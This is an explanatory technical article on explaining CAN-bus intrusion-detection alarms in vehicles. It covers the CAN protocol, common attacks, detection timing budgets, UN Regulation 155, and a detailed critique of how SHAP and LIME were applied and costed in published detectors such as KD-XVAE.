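# Explaining intrusion alarms in vehicles: SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and their runtime cost

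## What a vehicle's intrusion detector sees and how much time it has

An in-vehicle intrusion detection system is a program that monitors messages between a vehicle's internal computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack. A modern vehicle has 70 to 100 ECUs, which control everything from the engine to the door locks (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*).

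Many recent detectors are neural networks or sets of decision trees trained on recorded traffic. They output a verdict, sometimes with the name of an attack, but no reasons. Several methods try to explain the verdict afterwards. SHAP and LIME assign each part of the input a number for its contribution to the verdict, and a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have reversed the verdict. Most of these methods run the detector repeatedly on altered input. Whether this is practical in a vehicle depends on how fast messages arrive and on who is waiting for the answer.

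### The CAN bus

Most of this traffic runs over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which the German supplier Bosch began to develop in 1983. All the ECUs on one part of the vehicle's network share a twisted pair of wires, and each ECU receives whatever the others transmit.

ECUs send data in frames. A standard frame starts with an 11-bit identifier (29 bits in the extended format), followed by a length code, 0 to 8 bytes of data, a 15-bit checksum and a slot in which receivers acknowledge the frame. The identifier marks the type of message, such as "wheel speeds", and the frame has no field for a sender or recipient. Each ECU keeps the frames whose identifiers it needs and ignores the rest.

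The identifier also sets the message's priority. Suppose the stability control unit starts to send its yaw-rate message, identifier 220h, at the same instant as the engine controller starts to send message 316h (the h marks a hexadecimal number). In binary these identifiers begin 010 and 011, so the first difference comes at the third bit, where the stability unit sends a 0 and the engine controller sends a 1. On this wire a 0 overrides a 1, so the engine controller reads back a 0, stops sending and tries again when the wire is free. The frame with the lowest identifier always goes first, and the contention does not delay it.

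The data bytes usually hold several quantities, which engineers call signals. On Hyundai cars, frame 386h holds the speeds of all four wheels, plus check values and counters. Carmakers keep a file, the CAN database, that gives the position, scale and unit of every signal. Outsiders seldom have it, and without it a frame's data are just a string of up to 64 bits. An explanation method can therefore identify "data byte 3" on any car, but it can identify "front left wheel speed" only with the database.

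Nothing in a frame proves who sent it. The checksum catches accidental errors, but an attacker can easily compute a valid one for a forged frame. Ghadi and Mohd (2026), in *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks*, describe two ways attackers have gained access to the CAN network. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek entered an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over a wireless link to its entertainment system and from there sent messages to safety-critical ECUs. In a cruder attack, which worked on some Toyota RAV4s, a thief connects a device to the CAN wiring behind a headlight and uses it to imitate the unit that reports a valid key.

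### The main attacks

Flooding, the CAN version of a denial-of-service attack, exploits the priority rule. The attacker sends frames with identifier 000h, which has the highest priority, as fast as possible, so legitimate messages have to wait. In fuzzing, the attacker sends random identifiers and data and needs no knowledge of the car. Spoofing takes more preparation because the attacker forges frames under a real identifier, such as the one for engine speed, while the genuine ECU keeps transmitting. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this fabrication in *X-CANIDS* and point out that an attacker can place each forged frame directly after a genuine one, so that receivers act on the forgery.

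A suspension attack silences an ECU. CAN controllers count their own transmission errors and disconnect once the count passes 255, so an attacker who provokes errors can force a healthy ECU off the bus. A masquerade attack combines suspension with spoofing. The attacker silences the real sender and transmits in its place. In a replay attack, the attacker records legitimate traffic and resends it later, when a door-unlock command or a braking message no longer fits the situation.

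These attacks leave different traces. Flooding and fuzzing change which identifiers appear and how often. Spoofing raises the rate of one identifier to about double or more. Suspension leaves only a gap in the traffic. A careful masquerade preserves identifiers and timing, so it can be detected only from the content of the data. A detector that receives only identifiers therefore cannot catch a careful masquerade, and no explanation of its decisions can include a forged speed value, because the speed was never in its input.

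### From messages to a verdict

An intrusion detector may take as input a single frame or a window, which is either a run of consecutive messages or a stretch of time. The detector converts this input into features, the numbers its model computes with. These may be the raw bits, a sequence of identifiers, decoded signals such as steering angle, or hand-built statistics such as the time since the last message with the same identifier.

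Detectors also differ in how they learn. A classifier learns from messages or windows of traffic that someone has labelled as normal or as a particular attack. An autoencoder learns from normal traffic only. It compresses its input into a much smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The difference between the input and the rebuilt copy is the reconstruction error. Because the autoencoder has trained only on normal traffic, it tends to rebuild attacks poorly, and an error above a set threshold raises the alarm.

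Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026), in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, put a classifier and an autoencoder side by side on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure for one task. Their classifier splits the identifier and data of a single frame into 20 four-bit numbers and feeds them in two steps to a small recurrent network of about 6,200 parameters. It keeps nothing from one frame to the next, so it cannot distinguish an exact replay of a frame from the original. It made 11 mistakes on 620,200 test frames, but flaws in the dataset, discussed later, make such scores less impressive than they look.

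The autoencoder on the same chip takes a window of 100 successive identifiers, written as a grid of 100 by 12 bits, and ignores the data bytes. Its reconstruction error is the number of bits it reproduces incorrectly. For one car, a 2010 Hyundai Sonata, Khandelwal and Shreejith set the alarm threshold at 73 wrong bits out of 1,200, the lowest value that gave no false alarms on 150 windows of normal traffic set aside for choosing it. The detector caught 412 of 415 windows with flooding and 393 of 417 with forged messages under selected identifiers. None of these attack windows were in its training data.

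According to Ghadi and Mohd, detectors trained on labelled data have high accuracy and clear boundaries but generalise poorly to attacks outside the training set. Those trained on unlabelled traffic cope better with unknown attacks, but they raise more false alarms and their results are harder to interpret. In the FPGA design, for example, the ECU receives the name of an attack when the classifier raises an alarm. When only the autoencoder raises one, the ECU receives the label "unclassified anomaly" for a block of 100 messages, and somebody has to find out what was unusual about them.

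A third way of building windows starts from decoded signals. Jeong and colleagues keep the latest value of each signal in a buffer, sample 107 signals every 5 ms and stack 150 samples, so each input spans 0.75 seconds. Explanations can then refer to signals by the names engineers use. However, when an attacker silences an ECU, its last values stay in the buffer and look like signals that happen not to change.

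Three sets of recordings recur in the cases that follow:

- **HCRL Car-Hacking**, from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab at Korea University, holds about 17.6 million messages with flooding, fuzzing and spoofing of engine speed and gear. Khandelwal and Shreejith describe it as logged from real vehicles during live injection, while Ghadi and Mohd class it as semi-synthetic.
- **CICIoV2024**, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, comes from a 2019 Ford and covers flooding plus spoofing of speed, engine speed, accelerator and steering wheel.
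- **The X-CANIDS recordings** hold about 27 million messages from a 2017 Hyundai Sonata, six drives through Seoul and one session at standstill, to which Jeong and colleagues added simulated attacks for testing.

### What counts as an explanation

A post-hoc explanation describes why a detector made a particular decision. A separate procedure computes the explanation after the decision, without changing the detector. For example, after a classifier flags a frame, a program feeds the classifier altered copies of that frame and reports that the decision depended on the frame's identifier.

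A local explanation gives the reason for a single decision, for example that a frame raised the alarm because its fourth data byte was 255. A global explanation describes the detector's behaviour over many inputs. It might show that, across a whole test drive, the identifier influenced decisions more than any data byte did. Analysts often build global explanations by averaging local ones, but an average can hide that the detector treats flooding and spoofing quite differently.

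Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the detector computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Suppose an attacker forges the engine speed, and the detector reacts only because the forged frames arrive too close together. An explanation that names engine speed correctly identifies the forged signal but misstates why the detector raised the alarm. Researchers can easily miss this mistake because they usually know which signal they attacked and are pleased to see it ranked first.

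Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or when the input changes slightly. If one run on a flagged window attributes the alarm to the gear message and a second run on the same window attributes it to the wheel speeds, an analyst cannot rely on either. Methods that draw random samples can have this problem, and drawing more samples to reduce it takes more time.

### The time budget

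At 500 kbit/s, a common speed for the buses that control engine and chassis, a bit lasts 2 microseconds. A standard frame with 8 data bytes takes 111 bits, including the compulsory pause after it, or 0.22 ms. To keep the ECUs synchronised, the protocol also inserts an extra bit after five identical bits in a row, which in the worst case adds 24 bits and brings the frame to 0.27 ms. The bus can thus carry roughly 3,700 to 4,500 full-length frames per second. The flooding in the Car-Hacking recordings, one frame every 0.3 ms, would alone fill about three quarters of that capacity or more.

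Normal traffic is lighter but still dense. Jeong and colleagues measured an average of about 2,181 messages per second on the Hyundai's chassis bus, or one every 0.46 ms. Of the 62 identifiers on that bus, 16 repeat every 10 ms and account for 1,600 of the 2,181 messages. These come from the engine, transmission, traction control, stability control and power steering. Some status messages appear only once a second or less often.

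| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| One full-length standard frame at 500 kbit/s | 0.22–0.27 ms |
| Average gap between messages on the Hyundai bus | 0.46 ms |
| Cycle of the fastest control messages on that bus | 10 ms |
| Arrival of 100 messages on that bus | 46 ms |
| FPGA classifier, one frame | 0.25 ms |
| FPGA autoencoder, one block of 100 frames | 0.42 ms |

Khandelwal and Shreejith measured the two FPGA timings on an embedded development board, not in a moving car, with messages from the datasets already loaded in a buffer. The timings include some operating-system overhead, which a leaner installation would reduce. The 0.42 ms excludes the wait for 100 frames to arrive. Khandelwal and Shreejith put that wait at 1 ms for a bus carrying 10,000 messages per second, but 100 messages would take 10 ms at that rate and 46 ms on the Hyundai. A detector that works on windows can therefore take a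 hundred times as long to collect its input as to process it.

Some published detectors are too slow to check every message on the Hyundai bus. In the comparison that Khandelwal and Shreejith compiled, NovelADS needs 128.7 ms per 100 frames on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, and MTH-IDS needs 0.574 ms per frame on a Raspberry Pi 3. Both would fall steadily behind unless they skipped messages. Khandelwal and Shreejith caution that the comparison mixes very different hardware, so the timings reflect the hardware as well as the algorithms.

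The same figures give a rough estimate of how long an explanation takes. The usual measure of this work is the model query, one evaluation of the detector on one input. At 0.25 ms per query, a method that needs 1,000 queries occupies the FPGA classifier for a quarter of a second, during which about 545 new messages arrive. If the classifier must also keep monitoring the bus, the Hyundai's 2,181 messages per second use more than half of its capacity of about 4,000, and the 1,000 queries would take about 0.55 seconds. Adding a second copy of the circuit or processing queries in batches would shorten this. The figure of 1,000 is only illustrative, and the number of queries varies widely between real methods.

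### Who is waiting for the explanation

An automatic response leaves the least time for an explanation. An alarm alone doesn't show which identifier to block or which ECU to cut off, but an explanation could in principle. To act before the next genuine control message, the vehicle has 10 ms for detection and explanation together. The FPGA classifier could answer about 40 queries in that time if it did nothing else. Some responses allow even less time. Khandelwal and Shreejith describe an earlier system, iForest, that transmits an error frame when it classifies a message as malicious, so that the other ECUs never accept it. The error frame must be sent while the message is still being transmitted, within about a quarter of a millisecond, and they warn that false alarms would block legitimate messages in the same way.

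Detection can use up the available time before any explanation begins. Jeong and colleagues measured 38 to 73 ms from input to alert on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer for vehicles, and concluded that without further optimisation their system is too slow to trigger an automatic response. A car at 100 km/h covers two metres in 73 ms. A wrong explanation is also most harmful when the response is automatic, because the vehicle might block brake messages when the forged messages used the engine's identifier.

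A driver or a remote operator works on a scale of seconds. Reading a warning takes about one second, in which the same car travels 28 metres, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds before the explanation arrives matters little. The explanation's length is a stricter limit. A driver can use "speed display unreliable" but not a ranking of 107 signals. An operator who supervises many vehicles could take in somewhat more, but would need the main suspect to stay the same while they read.

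Forensic analysis can take hours or days and run on a server, so explanation latency, the time to compute one explanation, hardly matters for a single alarm, although it adds up over a fleet that produces thousands of alarms. Investigators need the vehicle to have kept the evidence. At 16 bytes per message for time, identifier and data, the Hyundai bus produces about 125 MB an hour, which is modest for a modern storage chip. They also need the exact version of the detector that raised the alarm, because a post-hoc explanation computed on an updated model describes the wrong model.

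### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A manufacturer must satisfy it to get a vehicle type approved in the countries that apply it. Paragraph 7.3.7 of the current consolidated text, which includes amendments up to January 2025, requires the manufacturer to take measures for the vehicle type to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks", to support its own monitoring of threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, and to provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful attacks. (Jeong and colleagues cite this passage as 7.3.5, which in the current text concerns aftermarket software.)

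Other paragraphs require continual monitoring that includes vehicles already on the road and can detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers. When a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe". The manufacturer must also report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. No part of the text sets a limit in milliseconds.

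An annex to the regulation lists specific threats and mentions CAN by name. Measures to detect and recover from flooding of a CAN bus "shall be employed", while measures to detect malicious internal messages, a broader category that includes spoofing and masquerade, "should be considered". The regulation requires the detection capability but leaves the means to the manufacturer, so Jeong and colleagues go slightly beyond its wording when they write that it requires carmakers to install intrusion detection systems.

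The regulation does not require anyone to explain a detector's verdict. Its closest requirement is for forensic data, which a manufacturer could plausibly meet with good logs and no explanation method. An explanation might still be useful in practice, by helping an analyst get through those logs faster. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposed changes from April and May 2026 on vehicles built in several stages, separate approval of components, and the risks that remote operators bring to automated vehicles. Its summaries mention no duty to explain an alarm.

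## SHAP on a small CAN detector: the KD-XVAE study

*Transforming In-Vehicle Network Intrusion Detection* (Yağız, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2024) presents KD-XVAE, an intrusion detector for the CAN bus. Its classifier has 1,669 parameters, about a quarter as many as the FPGA classifier described above. The paper uses SHAP to identify which parts of a message led to an alarm. It reports how fast the detector runs but not how long an explanation takes. Estimating that time requires some detail on how SHAP works.

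SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for computing Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In SHAP, the participants are the input features and the proceeds are the detector's output.

### Dividing one alarm among three features

Suppose a detector reads three features of a message: its identifier, one data byte, and the interval since the last message with the same identifier. It outputs the estimated probability of an attack. An attacker forges engine message 316h with a data byte of 255 and sends it half a millisecond after the genuine one. The detector outputs 0.95, while its average output on normal traffic is 0.05. The Shapley values divide the difference, 0.90, among the three features.

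A coalition is a set of features that keep their actual values while the others count as absent. The value function, written v, gives the detector's output for each coalition. Three features form eight coalitions, here with invented outputs:

| Features present | Detector's output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Identifier | 0.15 |
| Data byte | 0.10 |
| Interval | 0.35 |
| Identifier and data byte | 0.25 |
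| Identifier and interval | 0.80 |
| Data byte and interval | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.95 |

The identifier's marginal contribution is the amount by which it raises the output when it joins a coalition. This amount depends on which features are already there. On its own the identifier adds 0.10, but it adds 0.50 when the other two are present. Shapley's solution is to add the features one at a time in every possible order and average the results:

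| Order of arrival | Identifier | Data byte | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, byte, interval | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Identifier, interval, byte | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Byte, identifier, interval | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Byte, interval, identifier | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Interval, identifier, byte | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Interval, byte, identifier | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.10** | **0.50** |

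The three values sum to 0.90, and adding the baseline of 0.05 gives the detector's output of 0.95. The general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a coalition that does not contain i, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over all such coalitions. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the first bracket as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For the identifier, the formula gives (1/3)(0.10) + (1/6)(0.15) + (1/6)(0.45) + (1/3)(0.50) = 0.30, which matches the table.

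Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values must sum to the total, interchangeable features must receive equal values, and a feature that never changes the output must receive zero. If two value functions are added, each feature's value for the combined function must equal the sum of its values for the two.

Even under these conditions, removing the identifier lowers the output by 0.50, from 0.95 to 0.45, rather than by its Shapley value of 0.30. The drop is larger because this detector reacts most strongly to a short interval on this particular identifier. The Shapley values split that joint effect between the two features, so readers cannot recover it from the three numbers alone.

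### Estimating the values with KernelSHAP

A detector cannot process a message that has no identifier, so an "absent" feature needs a substitute value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which works with any model and takes the substitutes from a background set of example inputs. For the coalition in which only the interval is present, KernelSHAP keeps the forged message's interval, copies the identifier and data byte from one background message, and runs the detector on the mixture. It repeats this for every background message and averages the outputs, which gives the 0.35 in the example. Some of these mixtures are messages that no vehicle would send, a problem that a later section discusses.

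Shapley values depend on the background set. If every background message had the same identifier as the flagged message, 316h, replacing the identifier with a background value would change nothing. Its Shapley value would then be zero, however much the detector relied on it. An explanation therefore compares the flagged message with a particular set of background messages, and readers need to know which ones were used.

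Another option is to draw the substitute values only from background messages that match the features still present, instead of from all background messages. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give the same values only when the features are independent. CAN features are not independent, because the identifier determines what the data bytes mean. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the matching method, but then assume independence to make the calculation practical.

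The other difficulty is the number of coalitions, which doubles with every feature. Three features have 8 coalitions and twenty have about a million, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation. KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the detector's output from a base value plus one coefficient for each feature present. In this fit, a coalition of k features out of d has the weight

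(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all coalitions included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the three-feature example every partial coalition has a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50. With 32 features, a coalition of one weighs about 155 million times as much as a coalition of 16. The very small and very large coalitions matter most because they show the effect of a single feature most directly.

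By default, the SHAP software library samples 2,048 coalitions plus two for every feature, and the detector processes the whole background set for each coalition. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), evaluating the value function takes by far the most computation of any operation for complex models, so the number of model queries is a reasonable measure of the total computation.

Sampling also makes the explanations less stable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested this on tabular data such as credit records, not on vehicles. They drew five random background sets of 100 rows, a size that the official SHAP tutorials often use, and explained the same decisions with each. For one neural network trained on loan data, the top-ranked feature for the same applicant differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. Some of this variation may have come from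 the sampling of coalitions, which they could not fully control. Condensing the background into a few representative points made the runs agree better but moved the results away from those for the full training data.

### The detector

KD-XVAE groups messages into windows of 29 for the Car-Hacking recordings and 7 for CICIoV2024. Each Car-Hacking message supplies 11 numbers: a timestamp, the identifier, the data length and eight data bytes, so a window of them contains 319 numbers. A window counts as an attack if at least one of its messages was injected.

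A variational autoencoder then compresses the window to 32 numbers, called latent dimensions. Its training also pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero, so that similar windows tend to get similar values.

Two classifiers take the 32 latent numbers as input, a teacher with about 4,350 parameters and a student with 1,669. The student learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's output probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than a label does, for instance that a fuzzing window looked slightly like gear spoofing. This technique is called knowledge distillation, which is the "KD" in the name.

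The count of 1,669 parameters almost certainly leaves out the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that compresses each window. The vehicle would also have to run the encoder, so the count understates the size of the complete detector. Yağız and colleagues do not list the student's layers, but a network with 32 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and 5 outputs has exactly 1,669 parameters. Five outputs would cover normal traffic and the four attacks in Car-Hacking. A single encoder layer from 319 inputs to 32 outputs would need 10,240 parameters.

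Yağız and colleagues trained the system on 5% of the data, tested it on the other 95%, and report perfect scores for every attack in both datasets. They give an inference time of 0.3 ms per batch on a desktop with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. They compare this with the 10 ms cycle of the fastest CAN messages and conclude that the detector can run in real time. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) also sets a limit of less than 10 ms per packet.

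A vehicle's computer would be much slower than this desktop. The 0.3 ms also excludes the time to collect a window. At the message rate Jeong and colleagues measured on their Hyundai, 29 new messages take about 13 ms to arrive.

### What one explanation would cost

Yağız and colleagues applied SHAP to the 32 latent dimensions and had "significant challenges related to memory consumption and processing time", so they ran it on a smaller, balanced subset of 245,919 instances. They do not report the time per explanation, the size of the background set, or which SHAP method they used.

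With 32 features, the library samples 2 × 32 + 2,048 = 2,112 coalitions by default. With 100 background rows, one explanation needs about 211,200 model queries, roughly 200 times the 1,000 assumed earlier. An exact calculation would cover 2³² coalitions, or about 4.3 billion.

Converting queries to seconds is harder because "0.3 ms per batch" has two possible meanings. The phrase suggests that the detector takes 0.3 ms to process a whole batch, which the paper lists as 32 windows. However, the paper's timing formula divides the elapsed time by the batch size, so 0.3 ms would be the time for a single window. The table below shows both interpretations. Its figures are illustrations based on desktop speed, not measurements.

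| Task | If 0.3 ms covers 32 windows | If 0.3 ms covers one window |
|---|---|---|
| One model query | 0.009 ms | 0.3 ms |
| One explanation, 2,112 coalitions × 100 rows | 2 seconds | 63 seconds |
| One exact explanation, 1 background row | 11 hours | 15 days |
| One exact explanation, 100 background rows | 47 days | 4 years |
| 245,919 sampled explanations | 5.6 days | 180 days |

Even 2 seconds is 200 times the 10 ms limit, and about 4,300 more messages would arrive on the Hyundai bus in that time. An analyst investigating a single alarm could easily wait for either result. A remote operator might accept 2 seconds, but a minute would probably be too long.

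These estimates could be much too high for a well-optimised program. The teacher has 2.6 times as many parameters as the student, yet both take 0.3 ms, which suggests that most of the time goes into fixed overhead, such as starting each computation on the graphics card. The 211,200 queries involve only about 350 million multiplications, which a desktop graphics card could finish in well under a second in a single batch. Lundberg and Lee also describe Deep SHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks that does not sample coalitions. If Yağız and colleagues used something like it, the calculation above does not apply to their experiment.

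A measurement from outside the vehicle field suggests that the estimates are not unreasonable. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics card, to compute 9,000 KernelSHAP explanations with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows each. That is about 9.6 seconds per explanation, or 0.09 ms per query, which lies between the two values in the table.

The size of the background set may also explain the memory problems. At 4 bytes per number, the altered inputs for one explanation take up about 27 MB with 100 background rows and 2.7 GB with 10,000. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background only for small problems and a summary of it for larger ones.

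### The reported values for the identifier

Yağız and colleagues give mean SHAP values for the identifier in both classifiers, separately for each attack:

| Dataset | Attack | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking | Flooding | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Car-Hacking | Fuzzing | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Car-Hacking | Gear spoofing | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Car-Hacking | Engine speed spoofing | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CICIoV2024 | Flooding | 0.36 | 0.29 |
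| CICIoV2024 | Engine speed spoofing | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| CICIoV2024 | Speed spoofing | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| CICIoV2024 | Steering wheel spoofing | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CICIoV2024 | Accelerator spoofing | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The KD-XVAE study reports that the teacher's values are also higher for the data bytes, but gives no numbers. It describes the teacher as concentrating on specific features and the student as "more balanced and generalized".

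The numbers do not support this conclusion well. The student's value is between 79% and 83% of the teacher's in all nine rows. Such a nearly constant ratio looks like a difference in scale, because a real difference in what the two classifiers rely on would probably vary from attack to attack. SHAP values add up to the gap between the output and the baseline, so a classifier with less extreme outputs has smaller values for everything.

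These figures are more likely to be raw magnitudes than each feature's share of the total, although the researchers call them a "mean SHAP value ratio" in the section that reports them. If they were shares, a lower one for the identifier would be informative. But on CICIoV2024 the researchers assign every latent dimension to either the identifier or a data byte. The shares of these two groups would have to add up to 100%, so the student's could not be lower for both, as the reported figures are.

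It is also unclear which model the SHAP values describe. Yağız and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.99 on the subset used for SHAP, compared with 1.00 in the main tests. If they retrained the detector on the subset, the SHAP values explain a slightly different detector from the one with the perfect scores.

### Do the latent dimensions correspond to message fields?

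SHAP assigned its values to latent dimensions, not to parts of a message. To get a value for the identifier, Yağız and colleagues needed to know which dimensions represent it. They list the following correspondence, which they call "simplified":

| Message field | Latent dimensions, Car-Hacking | Latent dimensions, CICIoV2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 0, 11, 22 | none |
| Identifier | 1, 12, 23 | 0, 9, 18, 27 |
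| Data length | 2, 13, 24 | none |
| Data bytes | 3–10, 14–21, 25–31 | 1–8, 10–17, 19–26, 28–31 |

The pattern repeats every 11 latent dimensions on Car-Hacking and every 9 on CICIoV2024. Car-Hacking messages have 11 columns, in the order timestamp, identifier, length and data bytes. CICIoV2024 messages have nine, the identifier and eight data bytes. The 32 latent dimensions thus cycle through the input columns in exact order.

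The training objective does not require the encoder to put the identifier in dimensions 1, 12 and 23. Each layer of the encoder is dense, meaning that every output can depend on every input, so a latent dimension normally mixes many fields from many messages. The numbering of the dimensions is also arbitrary. If dimensions 1 and 7 swapped places and the connected weights moved with them, the autoencoder would rebuild its input and the latent numbers would fit the normal distribution just as well as before. A second training run from different starting weights would most likely arrange the information differently.

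If each dimension did represent the input column with the same number, the 32 dimensions would cover only the first two messages of a Car-Hacking window and ten of the eleven fields of the third. The classifier would miss any forged message among the other 26, so it could not reach a perfect score when one injected message anywhere in a window is enough to label the window an attack.

The most likely explanation is that someone assigned the column names to the latent dimensions by position. Yağız and colleagues describe no experiment that would show that the names match the dimensions. They also report that the timestamp had low importance on CICIoV2024, although the list for that dataset doesn't include the timestamp and none of its latent dimensions represents it.

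The SHAP values may still correctly describe how the student uses its 32 inputs. If dimension 12 has a high SHAP value, the student probably relies on it. But there is no support for concluding that "the identifier contributed 0.28" or that the identifier and data bytes are the most important fields. *LENS-XAI* (Yagiz and Goktas, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers, describes the result more cautiously, saying that SHAP highlighted "key latent features".

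The detector may well depend on the identifier, since flooding always uses 000h. The published values just can't confirm this.

Two fairly simple checks could help trace the explanations back to the original CAN fields. Researchers could change one field at a time in real windows, run the encoder, and record which latent dimensions move. They could also treat the encoder and student as one model and apply SHAP to the 319 original inputs. The library's default would be 2,686 coalitions, only 27% more than for the 32 latent dimensions, although each query would also have to run the encoder. The sample would be a far smaller fraction of all possible coalitions, so the results could be less stable. Summing each field's SHAP values over the 29 messages would give the identifier's contribution without any guess about the latent dimensions.

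### SHAP on named signals and across a fleet

A detector that reads decoded signals avoids the problem of unnamed features. In a 2024 Brazilian conference paper, *Modelos Interpretáveis com Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) na Detecção de Intrusões*, Dresch, Scherer and colleagues applied SHAP to the X-CANIDS recordings. They trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on 688 signals to recognise fuzzing and fabrication, and reported an average accuracy of 99.07%. They worked out the meaning of abbreviated signal names such as "SAS Angle" from public CAN databases and Hyundai repair manuals.

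For fabrication, the most influential signals included the angle and turning speed of the steering wheel, the odometer, and the estimated distance until the tank is empty. For fuzzing, they included an error status from the passenger weight sensor, several climate control signals, and the odometer. These names are much more useful to a mechanic than "latent dimension 12". Dresch and colleagues stress that SHAP makes a result interpretable only if someone knows what the signals mean.

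However, KD-XVAE also infers that the fuzzing attacker was mainly operating on the climate control units, because climate control signals rank high for that attack. But fuzzing is random and has no particular target, as the paper itself explains. SHAP shows which signals helped the classifier, and climate signals might help because they hardly change in normal driving, so random values stand out.

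The odometer's importance is a different kind of warning sign, because it may reflect a flaw in the experiment. An odometer only goes up, so each drive has its own range of readings. If the normal and attack examples came from different drives, the classifier could partly separate them by mileage without detecting any attack. Dresch and colleagues instead interpret the odometer's importance as evidence that the attacks tamper with the mileage. Exposing such flaws is one of SHAP's more valuable uses, but it only works if the reader asks why a signal matters.

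Dresch and colleagues do not report how long their explanations took. TreeSHAP is a faster exact method for tree-based models, and a later section covers its cost. Machado, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language-Based Explainable Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*, extend the work to Wi-Fi attacks and use a language model to turn SHAP results into sentences. The sentences make the results easier to read, but they would also make a wrong inference about the attacker more convincing.

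Taheri, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Federated Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems in Connected Vehicles*, compute explanations on each vehicle in a fleet. In federated learning, every vehicle trains a detector on its own data and sends only the model updates to a server, which combines them. In this system, each vehicle also sends SHAP and LIME results, which the server averages into a map of the most important features. The detector reached 96.71% accuracy on CICIoV2024, compared with 96.14% for a federated detector without explanations and 97.53% for models that each vehicle trained alone.

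The averaging is better suited to describing the whole fleet than to explaining a single attack. The server discards the sign of each value, so the map does not show whether a feature pointed towards an attack or towards normal traffic. The server also sets a feature to zero if its importance varies too much between vehicles, so if an attacker targeted only one car, the features that revealed the attack could disappear from the map.

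Taheri and colleagues report one timing result, that SHAP took about 1.8 times as long per sample as LIME. They give no absolute times, so the ratio doesn't show whether a SHAP explanation takes milliseconds or minutes. They simulated all ten vehicles on a computer with an Nvidia Tesla V100, another data-centre graphics card. They also describe the extra computation as proportional to the number of samples times the number of features. For KernelSHAP, this leaves out the number of coalitions and the size of the background set, which account for most of the computation in the KD-XVAE estimate.

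## LIME on vehicle detectors and its disagreement with SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a detector around one input with a much simpler model, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. Like KernelSHAP, it works with any detector and uses only the detector's outputs on altered inputs. The two methods can still rank different features as most important for the same alarm.

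### How LIME explains one alarm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with examples from text and images, where altering the input means removing words or patches. A CAN message has no words to remove, so the LIME software library treats tables of numbers differently. For a flagged message, it takes these steps:

1. It divides the values of each feature into ranges, by default at the quartiles of the training data. The top range of one data byte might be "above 10".
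2. It creates altered copies of the message by drawing a new range for every feature, in proportion to how common each range is in the training data, and then a value within it. For each copy it notes a 1 for every feature that stayed in its original range and a 0 for every feature that left it.
3. It runs the detector on each copy and records the output, such as the probability of fuzzing.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which falls as more features leave their original range.
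5. It fits a linear model that predicts the detector's output from the 1s and 0s, using a limited number of features.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with the loss and the weights

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

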